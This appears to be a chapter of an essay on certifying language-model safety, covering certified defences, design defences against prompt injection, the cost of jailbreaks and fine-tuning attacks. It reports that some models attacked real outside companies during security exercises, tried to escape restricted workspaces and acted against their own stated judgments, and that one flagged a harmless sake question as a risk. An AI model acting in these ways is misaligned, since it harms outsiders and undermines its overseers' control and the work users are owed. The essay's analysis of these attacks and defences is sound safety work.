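*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks that add tokens to a harmful request but leave the request itself intact. Its defence, erase-and-check, works with any filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The simplest version handles attacks that add up to d tokens at the end. It runs the filter on the message as received, then with the last token erased, then the last two, and so on up to d, and blocks the message if the filter flags any of these texts as harmful.

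If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the defence blocks the attack, whatever tokens were added.

The same argument works for tokens added elsewhere, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a received message of 30 tokens, up to six of which an attacker may have added, the numbers are:

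| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
| --- | --- |
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block, anywhere | 166 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 |

In tests where the added tokens could be scattered through the prompt, allowing for six of them took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, even with a small, fast filter.

Kumar and colleagues did not need to run any attacks to calculate the certified detection rate, because it equals the filter's detection rate on the original requests. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of the requests in AdvBench, and a smaller filter trained for the purpose caught all 120 in its test. By the 3/n rule, the second filter could miss up to 2.5% of similar requests. An attacker can also choose requests that the filter misses even without disguise.

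The proof covers exactly those messages that an attacker can make by adding at most d tokens, in the permitted places, to a request that the filter already flags. It doesn't cover reworded requests, such as the literary rewrites that Galisai and colleagues tested, because rewording removes some of the original tokens, and erasing tokens from the new message can't bring them back. The filter may still recognise a reworded request, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

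### Later certificates for text

SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate holds only if an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this is rarely true, because attack success rates fall gradually instead of dropping suddenly to zero. The paper proposes assuming only that such attacks fail with high probability, which it sets using measurements of known attacks. This is more realistic, but it makes the guarantee depend again on how closely future attacks resemble past ones.

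Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied smoothing to detectors of harmful text. In one version, the system hides each token with probability β before the detector reads the text, and repeats this many times. If an attacker replaces d tokens, the detector sees a difference only when at least one of them stays visible, which happens with probability 1 − β^d. The share of copies that the detector flags therefore can't fall by more than that:

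> share flagged after the attack ≥ share flagged before − (1 − β^d)

Suppose the system blocks a message when the detector flags more than half of the copies, and the detector flags 95% of them. If the system hides half the tokens, one replacement could lower the flagged share to 45%, so the certificate covers no replacements. If it hides 90% of the tokens, five replacements leave at least 54% flagged, but six could leave only 48%. Certifying five replacements therefore requires a detector that can recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its text.

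Chen and colleagues used a related method, which swaps tokens for random ones, to certify a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 token replacements. They certified a Llama 3 detector against an average of 6.41, but only within a padded region at the end of the prompt. A paraphrase needs far more than two replacements. Better mathematics alone cannot raise these figures much, because the bound is the best possible given only how often the detector flags the altered copies. Certifying more replacements would require a better detector or more information about how it works.

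Attack tests can make the same kind of defence look much stronger. When an attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to change what a request means, a strong automated attack still failed in more than 60% of cases. Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness made successful attacks harder to find but no less common.

Much larger certified radii have been reported since, but a certificate holds only if its proof is correct. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report an average certified radius of 14.6 token edits for a system that shows the model 70% of the tokens at a time and takes a majority vote. Their theorem states an easier condition than the one their proof derives. Under the proof's condition, the system can't certify even one edit, because a single replaced token would appear in 70% of the votes and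 could overturn a unanimous result. The defence did well against the attacks they tried, so it may be useful, but the radii are unproven, and few buyers could find such a mistake themselves.

Safety is even harder to guarantee over a whole conversation. If a model has at least a 95% chance of staying safe in each turn, whatever has happened before, its guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout falls to 60% over ten turns and 36% over twenty. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) improved on this multiplication in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* by grouping similar conversation states and bounding the risk within and between groups. Their certified chance of staying safe was 55% for GPT-4o over five turns and 32% over ten. For an older Llama 2 model, it was 2% over twenty.

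These guarantees cover attackers who change at most five characters of a reference message in each turn. They don't cover someone who leads the model step by step towards a harmful subject, which is a main reason to worry about long conversations. Liu and colleagues tested such attacks too, and the models stayed safe more often than the certified rates, but those are test results and aren't guaranteed. Liu and colleagues also estimated some worst-case quantities in their formulas from samples, which can miss the worst case.

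Other researchers have tried to define the set by meaning rather than by edits. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), for example, certifies that a text-comparison system gives stable results for a finite list of rewordings declared in advance. An auditor can extend the list, but the certificate doesn't cover a paraphrase that nobody listed, so the sceptic's first premise is true again for paraphrases.

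A classifier turns each text into a long list of numbers before deciding whether it is harmful. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, used these numbers to define the set to check. They drew boxes around the numbers for 10,000 known toxic texts and checked whether the classifier would flag every point in each box. This is easy to calculate exactly because the classifier's last step is simple enough to find the worst point in a box directly. In every configuration of boxes, all three classifiers they tested failed to flag some points.

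A hole may be harmless, since a box contains many points that no real text produces, and Kezins and colleagues couldn't turn the holes back into prompts. But even a box without holes would have been limited evidence. In a preliminary check of the largest classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts that hadn't been used to draw it, so a proof about that box would not have covered most new harmful texts, even without an attacker trying to avoid it.

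### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet provide security in practice, and that calling it a guarantee may lead people to neglect other protections. One reason is that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker alters a picture before the system sees it, the system can certify the wrong label. In their extreme example, a classifier that gives every input the same label with 75% probability would be useless but still get a certificate for every input.

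A certificate also covers only one way of measuring change. An attacker who uses a different measure, or who rotates a picture, may succeed with an attack that the certificate doesn't rule out. Certificates can even help attackers by showing them where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues want only trusted people to have access to certificates.

They acknowledge the argument that partial protection is better than none, but worry more about false confidence. How serious their objections are depends on the defence. Stable but wrong answers matter less for erase-and-check, which guarantees only that it will keep blocking requests its filter already blocks and never certifies a message as harmless. The objection about other kinds of change is much more serious for language models, because people can word the same request in countless ways and attackers don't have to limit themselves to a few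 edits.

### Theoretical limits on alignment and filtering

Better methods might certify larger radii, but two theoretical results suggest that some broader guarantees are impossible. Each result depends on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Wies and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. They assume that the bad part has a nonzero weight, however small, and that its text differs from the good part's by at least a fixed amount per sentence. Under these assumptions, they prove that some prompt makes the bad part dominate. The prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of how rare the bad behaviour is.

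Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million and each sentence of the prompt can multiply its odds by 1.65. About 28 sentences would bring it to even odds. If further training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only about 14 more. The theorem doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely, or if the system limits prompts to less than the necessary length. It also proves only that such a prompt exists. Finding one may be difficult, and a separate filter might stop it.

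*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that uses much less computation than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that take a minimum amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The model has enough time to work out what such a prompt means, but the filter doesn't. The paper also identifies a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is computationally infeasible.

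This rules out an external filter that uses little compute and is guaranteed to work for every possible model and prompt. It doesn't show that the filter on a particular product fails often, because the theorem concerns models that the researchers built for the proof. It also doesn't rule out filters as powerful as the model itself. Erase-and-check doesn't contradict either result, because its guarantee covers only a narrow set of prompts.

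### Guarantees from a system's design

Guarantees can be broader if they cover what the surrounding software allows rather than how the model responds. This works best against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't control the user's request. The designer can assume that hidden instructions will sometimes fool the model, and build the rest of the system so that those instructions can't trigger certain actions.

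*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which extends Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. Before any emails or web pages enter the system, the first model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second model extracts information from the untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks written security policies before each action.

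Suppose a user asks an assistant to find an invoice in their email and pay it. Instructions hidden in the invoice can't make the assistant forward the user's private messages, because the program contains no step that forwards anything. They could still change the account number the second model extracts. To prevent that, a policy might allow payments only to accounts the user has approved, or require the user to confirm a new one.

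The guarantee is that untrusted text can't add steps to the program and that data can go only where the policies allow. Neither protection depends on the model recognising an attack. The guarantee covers anything an attacker might write in the untrusted material, including reworded attacks and new classes of attack. The defender defines what is covered by where the text came from, which software can track, and so doesn't have to define what harmful text looks like.

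On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents that use tools, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Some tasks fit this design poorly. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, nobody can write the full program before reading the email. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and a policy that is too loose permits the action it should prevent.

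Several dangers remain:

- The second model may still believe false information and pass it on, for example in a misleading summary.
- Users who face frequent requests for confirmation may start approving them without reading.
- Private information can leak indirectly, for instance through the number of times the program repeats a visible action.
- The software that enforces the rules may contain bugs.

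Later papers balance security against usefulness in other ways. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) proposes labelling data by how trustworthy and confidential it is, and having software check the labels before an agent acts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. In the strictest design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. Instructions injected into those results can't influence the model, but the agent also can't adapt to what it finds.

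None of these designs stops jailbreaks, because they treat the user's request as trusted. The bank with the customer-service chatbot could get a strong guarantee that no incoming email can make the chatbot transfer money. It couldn't use the same method to guarantee that no customer will ever talk the chatbot into giving forbidden advice, because the harm would be in the text of the answer, and the software would have to recognise harmful text to block it.

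## Rating a model by what it costs to break

Testers can measure how much work it takes to get a chatbot to give help it is meant to refuse, though nobody can yet prove that it will resist every way of asking. A certifier could then replace "model X is safe" with a statement such as "two experienced testers with ordinary user accounts attacked model X for 40 hours and found no universal jailbreak". Buyers of safes and smartcards have relied on such claims for decades.

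### Minutes for safes, points for smartcards

UL, a US testing organisation, rates safes for burglary resistance. A TL-15 safe has withstood 15 minutes of attack with tools, and a TL-30 safe 30 minutes. Only "net working time" counts, meaning time when a tool is touching the safe, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store. Dean Safe, another retailer, says the testers stop the clock to replace a broken drill bit, so a real burglary would take longer than the rating suggests. The testers may use tools such as picks, carbide drills, cutting wheels and power saws. They work in pairs, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*.

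The letters in a safe's burglary rating are a short threat model. UL (2009) lists ten classes. For TL-15, testers attack only the door and front face, while for TL-15X6 they attack the body too. TRTL classes add cutting torches, and TXTL-60X6 adds explosives. If a burglar cuts through the back of a TL-15 safe, that doesn't show that the rating was wrong, because the test didn't cover the back. The buyer could have learned this from the label and paid for an X6 safe.

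The Common Criteria are an international framework for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls. Evaluators test a product against requirements that its developer has written down in a document called a Security Target, as the testing company atsec (2024) describes. For attacks, they estimate the "attack potential" needed to succeed by giving points for what the attacker must have. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, the general method gives up to 19 points for time (more than six months), 8 for expertise (several experts), 11 for secret knowledge of the product and 10 for difficulty of access. *Risk management-based security evaluation model for telemedicine systems* sets out the bands:

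| Total points | Attack potential required |
| --- | --- |
| 0–9 | Basic |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate |
| 20–24 | High |
| 25 or more | Beyond high |

An attack that takes several experts more than six months scores 27 on time and expertise alone, which puts it beyond the "high" rating, while one that an amateur can carry out within a week using public information scores 1.

Smartcard evaluators changed this method in a way that matters for language models. Their guide, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), separates the effort of inventing and demonstrating an attack (identification) from the effort of repeating it on another card (exploitation). It assumes that a different person does the repeating and has a step-by-step script from the inventor. The evaluators score each phase and add the two scores.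 These are the points for time and expertise:

| What the attacker needs | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| No special skill | 0 | 0 |
| Proficiency | 2 | 2 |
| An expert | 5 | 4 |
| Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |

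Suppose an expert needs two months to develop an attack, and a proficient technician can then repeat it in an afternoon. Identification scores 10 and exploitation scores 5, before any points for access or equipment. If the expert finds a secret key that all the cards share, exploitation scores 0 because the attack script can include the key.

Ratings can also fall over time. Once the certification bodies decide that a type of attack is mature, evaluators stop giving points for the time and expertise that went into developing it. The total of 15 could then drop towards 5 even though the card hasn't changed. This formally accounts for the spread of knowledge among attackers, and benchmark scores for language models have nothing like it.

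The evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a product, but the rating reflects how long the attack would take, which may be longer, so they are allowed to estimate. The guide requires them to base the estimate on measurements, not on intuition or lucky successes. The developer can dispute the result, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guide for the EU's own certification scheme, uses similar factors for larger devices.

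### Certified chips that fell anyway

Careful scoring did not protect buyers of chips from the German chipmaker Infineon. In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw, known as ROCA, in how Infineon's software library generated RSA keys, which people use to sign and encrypt data. Chips with Common Criteria certificates used this library. An attacker who had only the public half of a key, which is meant to be shared, could work out the private half with up to about $40,000 of rented computing for a key of the usual length. The attacker did not need access to the chip, so its physical defences made no difference. Estonia suspended the digital credentials on roughly 750,000 identity cards until their holders could update them.

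In 2024, a researcher at the French company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in another part of Infineon's cryptographic software. An expert with physical access to a device and about $11,000 of equipment could recover a secret key from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Users of affected YubiKeys, small devices for logging in to accounts, couldn't install a fix because the devices' software can't be updated.

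An evaluator can assess only attacks that somebody has thought of, so a high rating means that the easiest known attack is estimated to be difficult. The rating may still be useful after someone discovers a new attack. EUCLEAK, for example, required possession of the device, an expert and a laboratory, so it was much less dangerous to most owners than an attack that anyone could run over the internet.

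### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to price attacks on language models. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, published it in July 2026. It describes a search for universal jailbreaks of four leading models. The researchers began with 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, plus a few of their own. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 reinforce it, 17 change its form, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers tested 1,500 of them, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer.

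They tried the combinations on harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. To save money, the researchers ran the tests in three stages:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to continue or pass |
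| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | At least 50% |
| 2 | 24 | At least 50% |
| 3 | 72 | At least 75% |

A combination that passed the last stage in any domain counted as a universal jailbreak. Automated judges counted a response as a success only if it complied with the request, was relevant to the attacker's goal and contained at least half the harmful details on a checklist.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
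| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (estimate: more than $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (estimate: more than $14,200) |

Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. The expert was mostly more successful in the domains where random search had also done well, which suggests that random search can find a model's weak points cheaply, even if it understates how weak they are.

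Developers' priorities probably explain some of the pattern. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models. When the expert chose the combinations, Grok 4.3 had ten in biology and the newer Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other domains. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, points out in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that developers started with biology and that their voluntary commitments focused on it.

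### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 is the amount FAR.AI spent on querying Grok in the random search, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. That implies a total of about $3,700, and the same calculation for Gemini gives about $5,000. An attacker needs only one jailbreak and could stop there, so Timm and colleagues also model someone who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first that works:

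> expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

This attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Each remaining combination gets 103 attempts in total, including the first eight, which is enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one fairly reliably. If 10% of combinations survive the first test, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination. If one combination in 50 is universal and each attempt costs two cents, the attacker can expect to make 875 attempts and spend $17.50 to find one. The cost is higher if the successful combinations are mostly versions of one idea, because the attacker has to find that idea rather than any of several unrelated ones.

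This method puts the cost of breaking Grok between $102 for chemical weapons and $206 for cyberattacks. Yet *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* names cyberattacks as Grok's weakest domain, at an average of $24. The two methods rank the models in the same order but differ on which of Grok's domains is cheapest to break, probably because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates. A regulator trying to find where Grok most needed work would have to choose between the methods.

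The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models is a different kind of estimate, because FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and found no universal jailbreaks to divide by. By the 3/n bound, this suggests that at most about 0.3% of all such combinations are universal jailbreaks, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average.

Timm and colleagues describe the result as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, to find a universal jailbreak if one exists, but it is a lower limit on the *average* spending. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 attempts, for less than a third of the average cost. The clean result is also compatible with 300,000 undiscovered universal jailbreaks, which is 0.3% of 100 million combinations. The published limit is the same for both models, and for biology on the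 two weaker models, although the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. It is safer to read the limit as a measure of what the test could detect than as the price of breaking Claude or GPT.

The judges' errors add to the uncertainty. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the judges wrongly marked 2.3% of failed attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If those rates held everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 75% of requests would score about 58%, and it would have to work on about 98% to reach the 75% needed to pass. At those rates, it's very unlikely that 385 combinations would have passed against Grok, so the judges must do better on strong jailbreaks. But they probably still missed some jailbreaks that met the definition. The count also excludes attacks that work on 60% of requests, or only on the one request an attacker cares about.

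The responses may also have contained mistakes, since nobody checked whether the instructions would work. Such mistakes are unlikely to change the ranking, given how far apart the models were.

### What failing the Minimal Standard shows

FAR.AI also turned the test into a proposed rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered example of the listed jailbreaks can reliably make the model give dangerous help in the tested domains.

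A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. False alarms are too rare to explain 385 universal jailbreaks. The attacks combine building blocks that are mostly public, and other developers already use, and have publicly described, defences that stop these combinations. A model that fails therefore lacks protection that its developer could have provided. A regulator could act on a failure without knowing anything about future attacks.

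A pass rules out only a particular kind of weakness. Timm and colleagues state that meeting the standard "does not guarantee a secure model", and according to the announcement, a clean result is "not a certificate of safety". For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 when it tested the model in the summer of 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute had already found one for cyberattacks. The clean result could be because OpenAI's later fixes had stopped that attack by then, or because the institute had used a method that the standard leaves out.

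The standard also doesn't test whether a model is useful. All 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused every question would pass. China's question bank avoids this problem by limiting wrongful refusals. Gleave says Claude Fable 5 treated a question about how sake is fermented as a biology risk and passed it to a less capable model. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but a buyer comparing prices would want to know how much less helpful each model's protections make it on ordinary requests.

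Developers can also train to this test, as they can to any list of known attacks. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted copy of its findings before publication. This helps get weaknesses fixed, but it also makes the next version of the test easier to pass. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change and to test new models as they appear.

Its newer tests include open-weight models, which the July leaderboard left out. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% under attack. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the developer's filters, so judging it fairly may require a different standard.

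Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, rates newer closed models in a different unit. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance on chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries for an even chance of success against Gemini and about 50 against GPT. These figures measure single successes, not universal jailbreaks, so converting them into dollars would not make them comparable to FAR.AI's figures.

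### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its tests include adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI left out. The 40-fold gap between two models released six months apart comes from these tests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, the institute's Xander Davies said one model took about ten minutes to jailbreak and the other more than seven hours.

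The team broke the older model in ten minutes with a public attack it already knew. Smartcard evaluators would count that time mostly as exploitation, while the seven hours on the newer model are closer to identification. The gap is real progress, since an attacker with only public methods could break the older model almost at once. But it doesn't show that inventing an attack became 40 times harder, because nobody measured how long inventing one for the older model would have taken.

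Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric". A break that takes one team seven hours could take another seven days, and the same team gets faster as it learns. The institute's experts develop better attacks as defences improve, so a rise in hours may understate the improvement. At the time of the talk, the team had broken every system it had tested, taking from about 30 minutes to about five hours on the latest models from different developers.

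In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the larger gains in robustness to deliberate work on filters and training, so buyers can't assume that the newest or most capable model is the hardest to break.

By the summer of 2026, Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break the best-defended models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate is consistent with the months the UK institute spent developing its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers.

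### Objections to a price

*A published jailbreak costs the next user almost nothing.* A $14,200 search works out at about $14 per person if a thousand people use the result, and people who copy it from a forum pay nothing. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In tests that simulated low-skill attackers, success rates were 98% to 100% in every domain.

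The smartcard method reports the difficulty of finding an attack separately from the difficulty of repeating it. For a hosted model, the time the developer takes to block an attack after learning of it matters as much. Smartcards often can't be updated, as GlobalPlatform notes, whereas a company that runs its own model can change the filters for everyone in a day. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks partly because they expected developers to have blocked the originals. Attackers therefore have a reason to keep a good jailbreak secret, and Gleave compares the best ones to undisclosed software flaws. The Joint Interpretation Library calls its assumption that attackers share methods freely a worst case, since rival criminals may not help each other.

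That reply fails for open-weight models. A developer can release a safer version but can't change the copies people already have. The cost of repeating a known attack on those copies stays near zero.

*Automation keeps lowering the price of breaking a model.* Timm and colleagues calculate that an attacker who runs the full test of 103 attempts on every combination would typically spend about $3,300 to break Gemini in one domain. An attacker who first tests three requests on each combination, and drops the combinations that do badly, would spend about $285. The model is equally strong in both cases, so the saving comes only from how the attacker budgets. Better tools for writing and adapting attacks would lower the price further.

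A rating in dollars therefore needs a date, and someone has to repeat the test. Comparisons between models tested at the same time stay valid longer than the dollar amounts. Timm and colleagues varied the first test, the definition of "universal" and the other settings, and the models' ranking never changed. A certifier could also copy the smartcard evaluators and lower a model's rating when an attack becomes routine, without waiting for the certificate to expire.

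*The estimate assumes particular tools.* The $58 covers only the fees for using the model, not the salaries of the people who built FAR.AI's toolkit or any accounts an attacker would lose after sending thousands of suspicious requests. A beginner would first need to build or obtain similar tools. A skilled attacker might pay far less, since more than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked against Grok.

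FAR.AI accepts this and presents the dollar figures as a comparison of difficulty, not as a market price. Ratings for safes also depend on particular tools, and they remain useful because the standard lists the tools. A price would mislead a buyer if it didn't specify the attacker. Another laboratory could check a claim such as "$58 in fees, for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit."

*The test left out adaptive attacks.* Timm and colleagues excluded them because running an adaptive search for every combination and request would have been too expensive, though they acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission matters a great deal for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because a serious attacker would turn to adaptive attacks after the fixed ones had failed. It matters little for Grok and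 Gemini, which failed an easier test.

A minimum standard arguably doesn't need the hardest attacks, and cheap, repeatable tests let FAR.AI compare models under nearly equal conditions. These are good reasons for the standard, but not for treating the $14,200 as a measure of security. For models that pass, a certifier would also need to have experts test them for a stated number of hours, as the UK institute does, and publish the hours even when the experts find nothing.

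## Whether the tested system is the one people use

Testers who attack model X learn about one version of it, with particular instructions, tools, permissions and filters. Customers may use a different version. The name on the certificate stays the same even if the developer retrains the model, a vendor connects it to a database, or an office manager switches on a feature that the testers never saw.

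### From drafting emails to sending them

Suppose a company builds an email assistant on model X. The user pastes in a message, the model drafts a reply, and the user reads the draft before sending it. A laboratory tests and certifies the assistant. A month later, the company lets the model open attachments and send replies on its own, without changing its weights.

*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on AI certification, compares two similar assistants and argues that a single approval for both would hide the decision that created the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hidden instructions in a malicious email fool the model in both assistants 1% of the time, but users check only the first assistant's drafts and catch 19 out of 20 bad ones. The first then sends a bad reply to one malicious email in 2,000, and the second to one in 100. The laboratory would measure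 the same 1% for both, though the second is 20 times as likely to send a bad reply, not counting any added risk from attachments.

| Result for the drafting assistant | Does it carry over to the sending assistant? |
| --- | --- |
| Success rate of jailbreaks that the user types | Largely, if the instructions and filters stay the same. But the tests covered harmful text, not harmful actions. |
| Share of malicious emails that fool the model | Roughly, for instructions in the body of an email. Each success can now do more harm. |
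| Share of bad drafts that users catch | No. Nobody reads the replies before they go out. |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in attachments | There is no result to carry over. |
| Assurance that the software can't send anything | No. The company removed that limit. |
| Audit of how the vendor handles reported problems | Yes, if the same team runs the new version. |

If the laboratory saved time by asking the model what it would do with its new permissions, the answers would be poor evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to replay a cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had started to attack an outsider. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four pieces, the model usually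 said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, yet it still attacked in every run they observed with all 16. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would harm real people, although for some of them the mismatch between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

### Instructions, updates and further training

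A change of instructions can alter a model's behaviour as much as a change of model. In one of the incidents that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of a security exercise. Anthropic replayed the moment of the mistake many times. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of the unaltered replays. When Anthropic added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and most of those runs involved only reading. When the operator's instructions prohibited access, it fell to zero. (The percentages fit a sample of 48 replays, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be about 6%.)

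A certificate for the version with the prohibition would not show how the system behaves if a customer deletes it, or whether the same words work on another model. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They note that a user would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where it might work better.

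Updating a model can improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another. Anthropic tested eight of its models on simulated security exercises that had no permitted solution, and on coding tasks that a model could finish only by breaking out of its restricted workspace. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the share of security exercises in which the model took a severely harmful action rose from 22% to 39%, while the share of coding tasks in which it tried to break out fell from 48% to 35%. A customer who upgraded could not have relied on the Opus 4.7 results.

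Customers can also change a model themselves by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, often their own. Several developers sell this as a service for models whose weights they keep private. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used such services to fine-tune models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on data that included 100 harmful examples. Each job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. OpenAI's checks on training data did not stop the jobs, nor did Amazon's checks for the Anthropic model. Google's service had no such checks.

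Murphy and colleagues then sent each model 60 harmful requests and had a judge score the responses from 0 (useless to the attacker) to 1. The strongest version of the method scored close to the maximum on every model. In tests on two small open-weight models, as few as ten harmful examples could remove nearly all refusals. The attack also took away little capability, and three of four OpenAI models did about as well as before on a standard test of general knowledge. These models are all old, and developers may have improved their checks, so the exact results may not hold for current products. Even so, a pass for the original model would be no evidence about the fine-tuned one.

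Training can change a model's behavior in areas the training data doesn't cover. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to cheat at its tasks by getting high scores without doing the work as intended. It then put the variant in a simplified simulation of a real cyberattack from earlier in 2026. The variant attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it without a company checking the data. Each fine-tuning job took Murphy and colleagues about 15 minutes on a data-centre chip. They argue that releasing any model that outsiders can fine-tune amounts to releasing a copy with no safeguards, and that developers should therefore show that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. If the weights are open, a certificate about dangerous abilities applies to everyone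 who downloads the model, provided the testers first fine-tuned it to draw those abilities out. A certificate about refusals applies only to people who leave the refusals in place. That may be enough for a hospital that runs the model unaltered, but it offers little protection against terrorists, who could remove the refusals.

### When a model recognises a test

Even if the laboratory tests exactly the product that customers use, the model may detect the test and behave differently. Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory tests accurately measured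 the cars on sale, but the results didn't predict the cars' emissions on the road.

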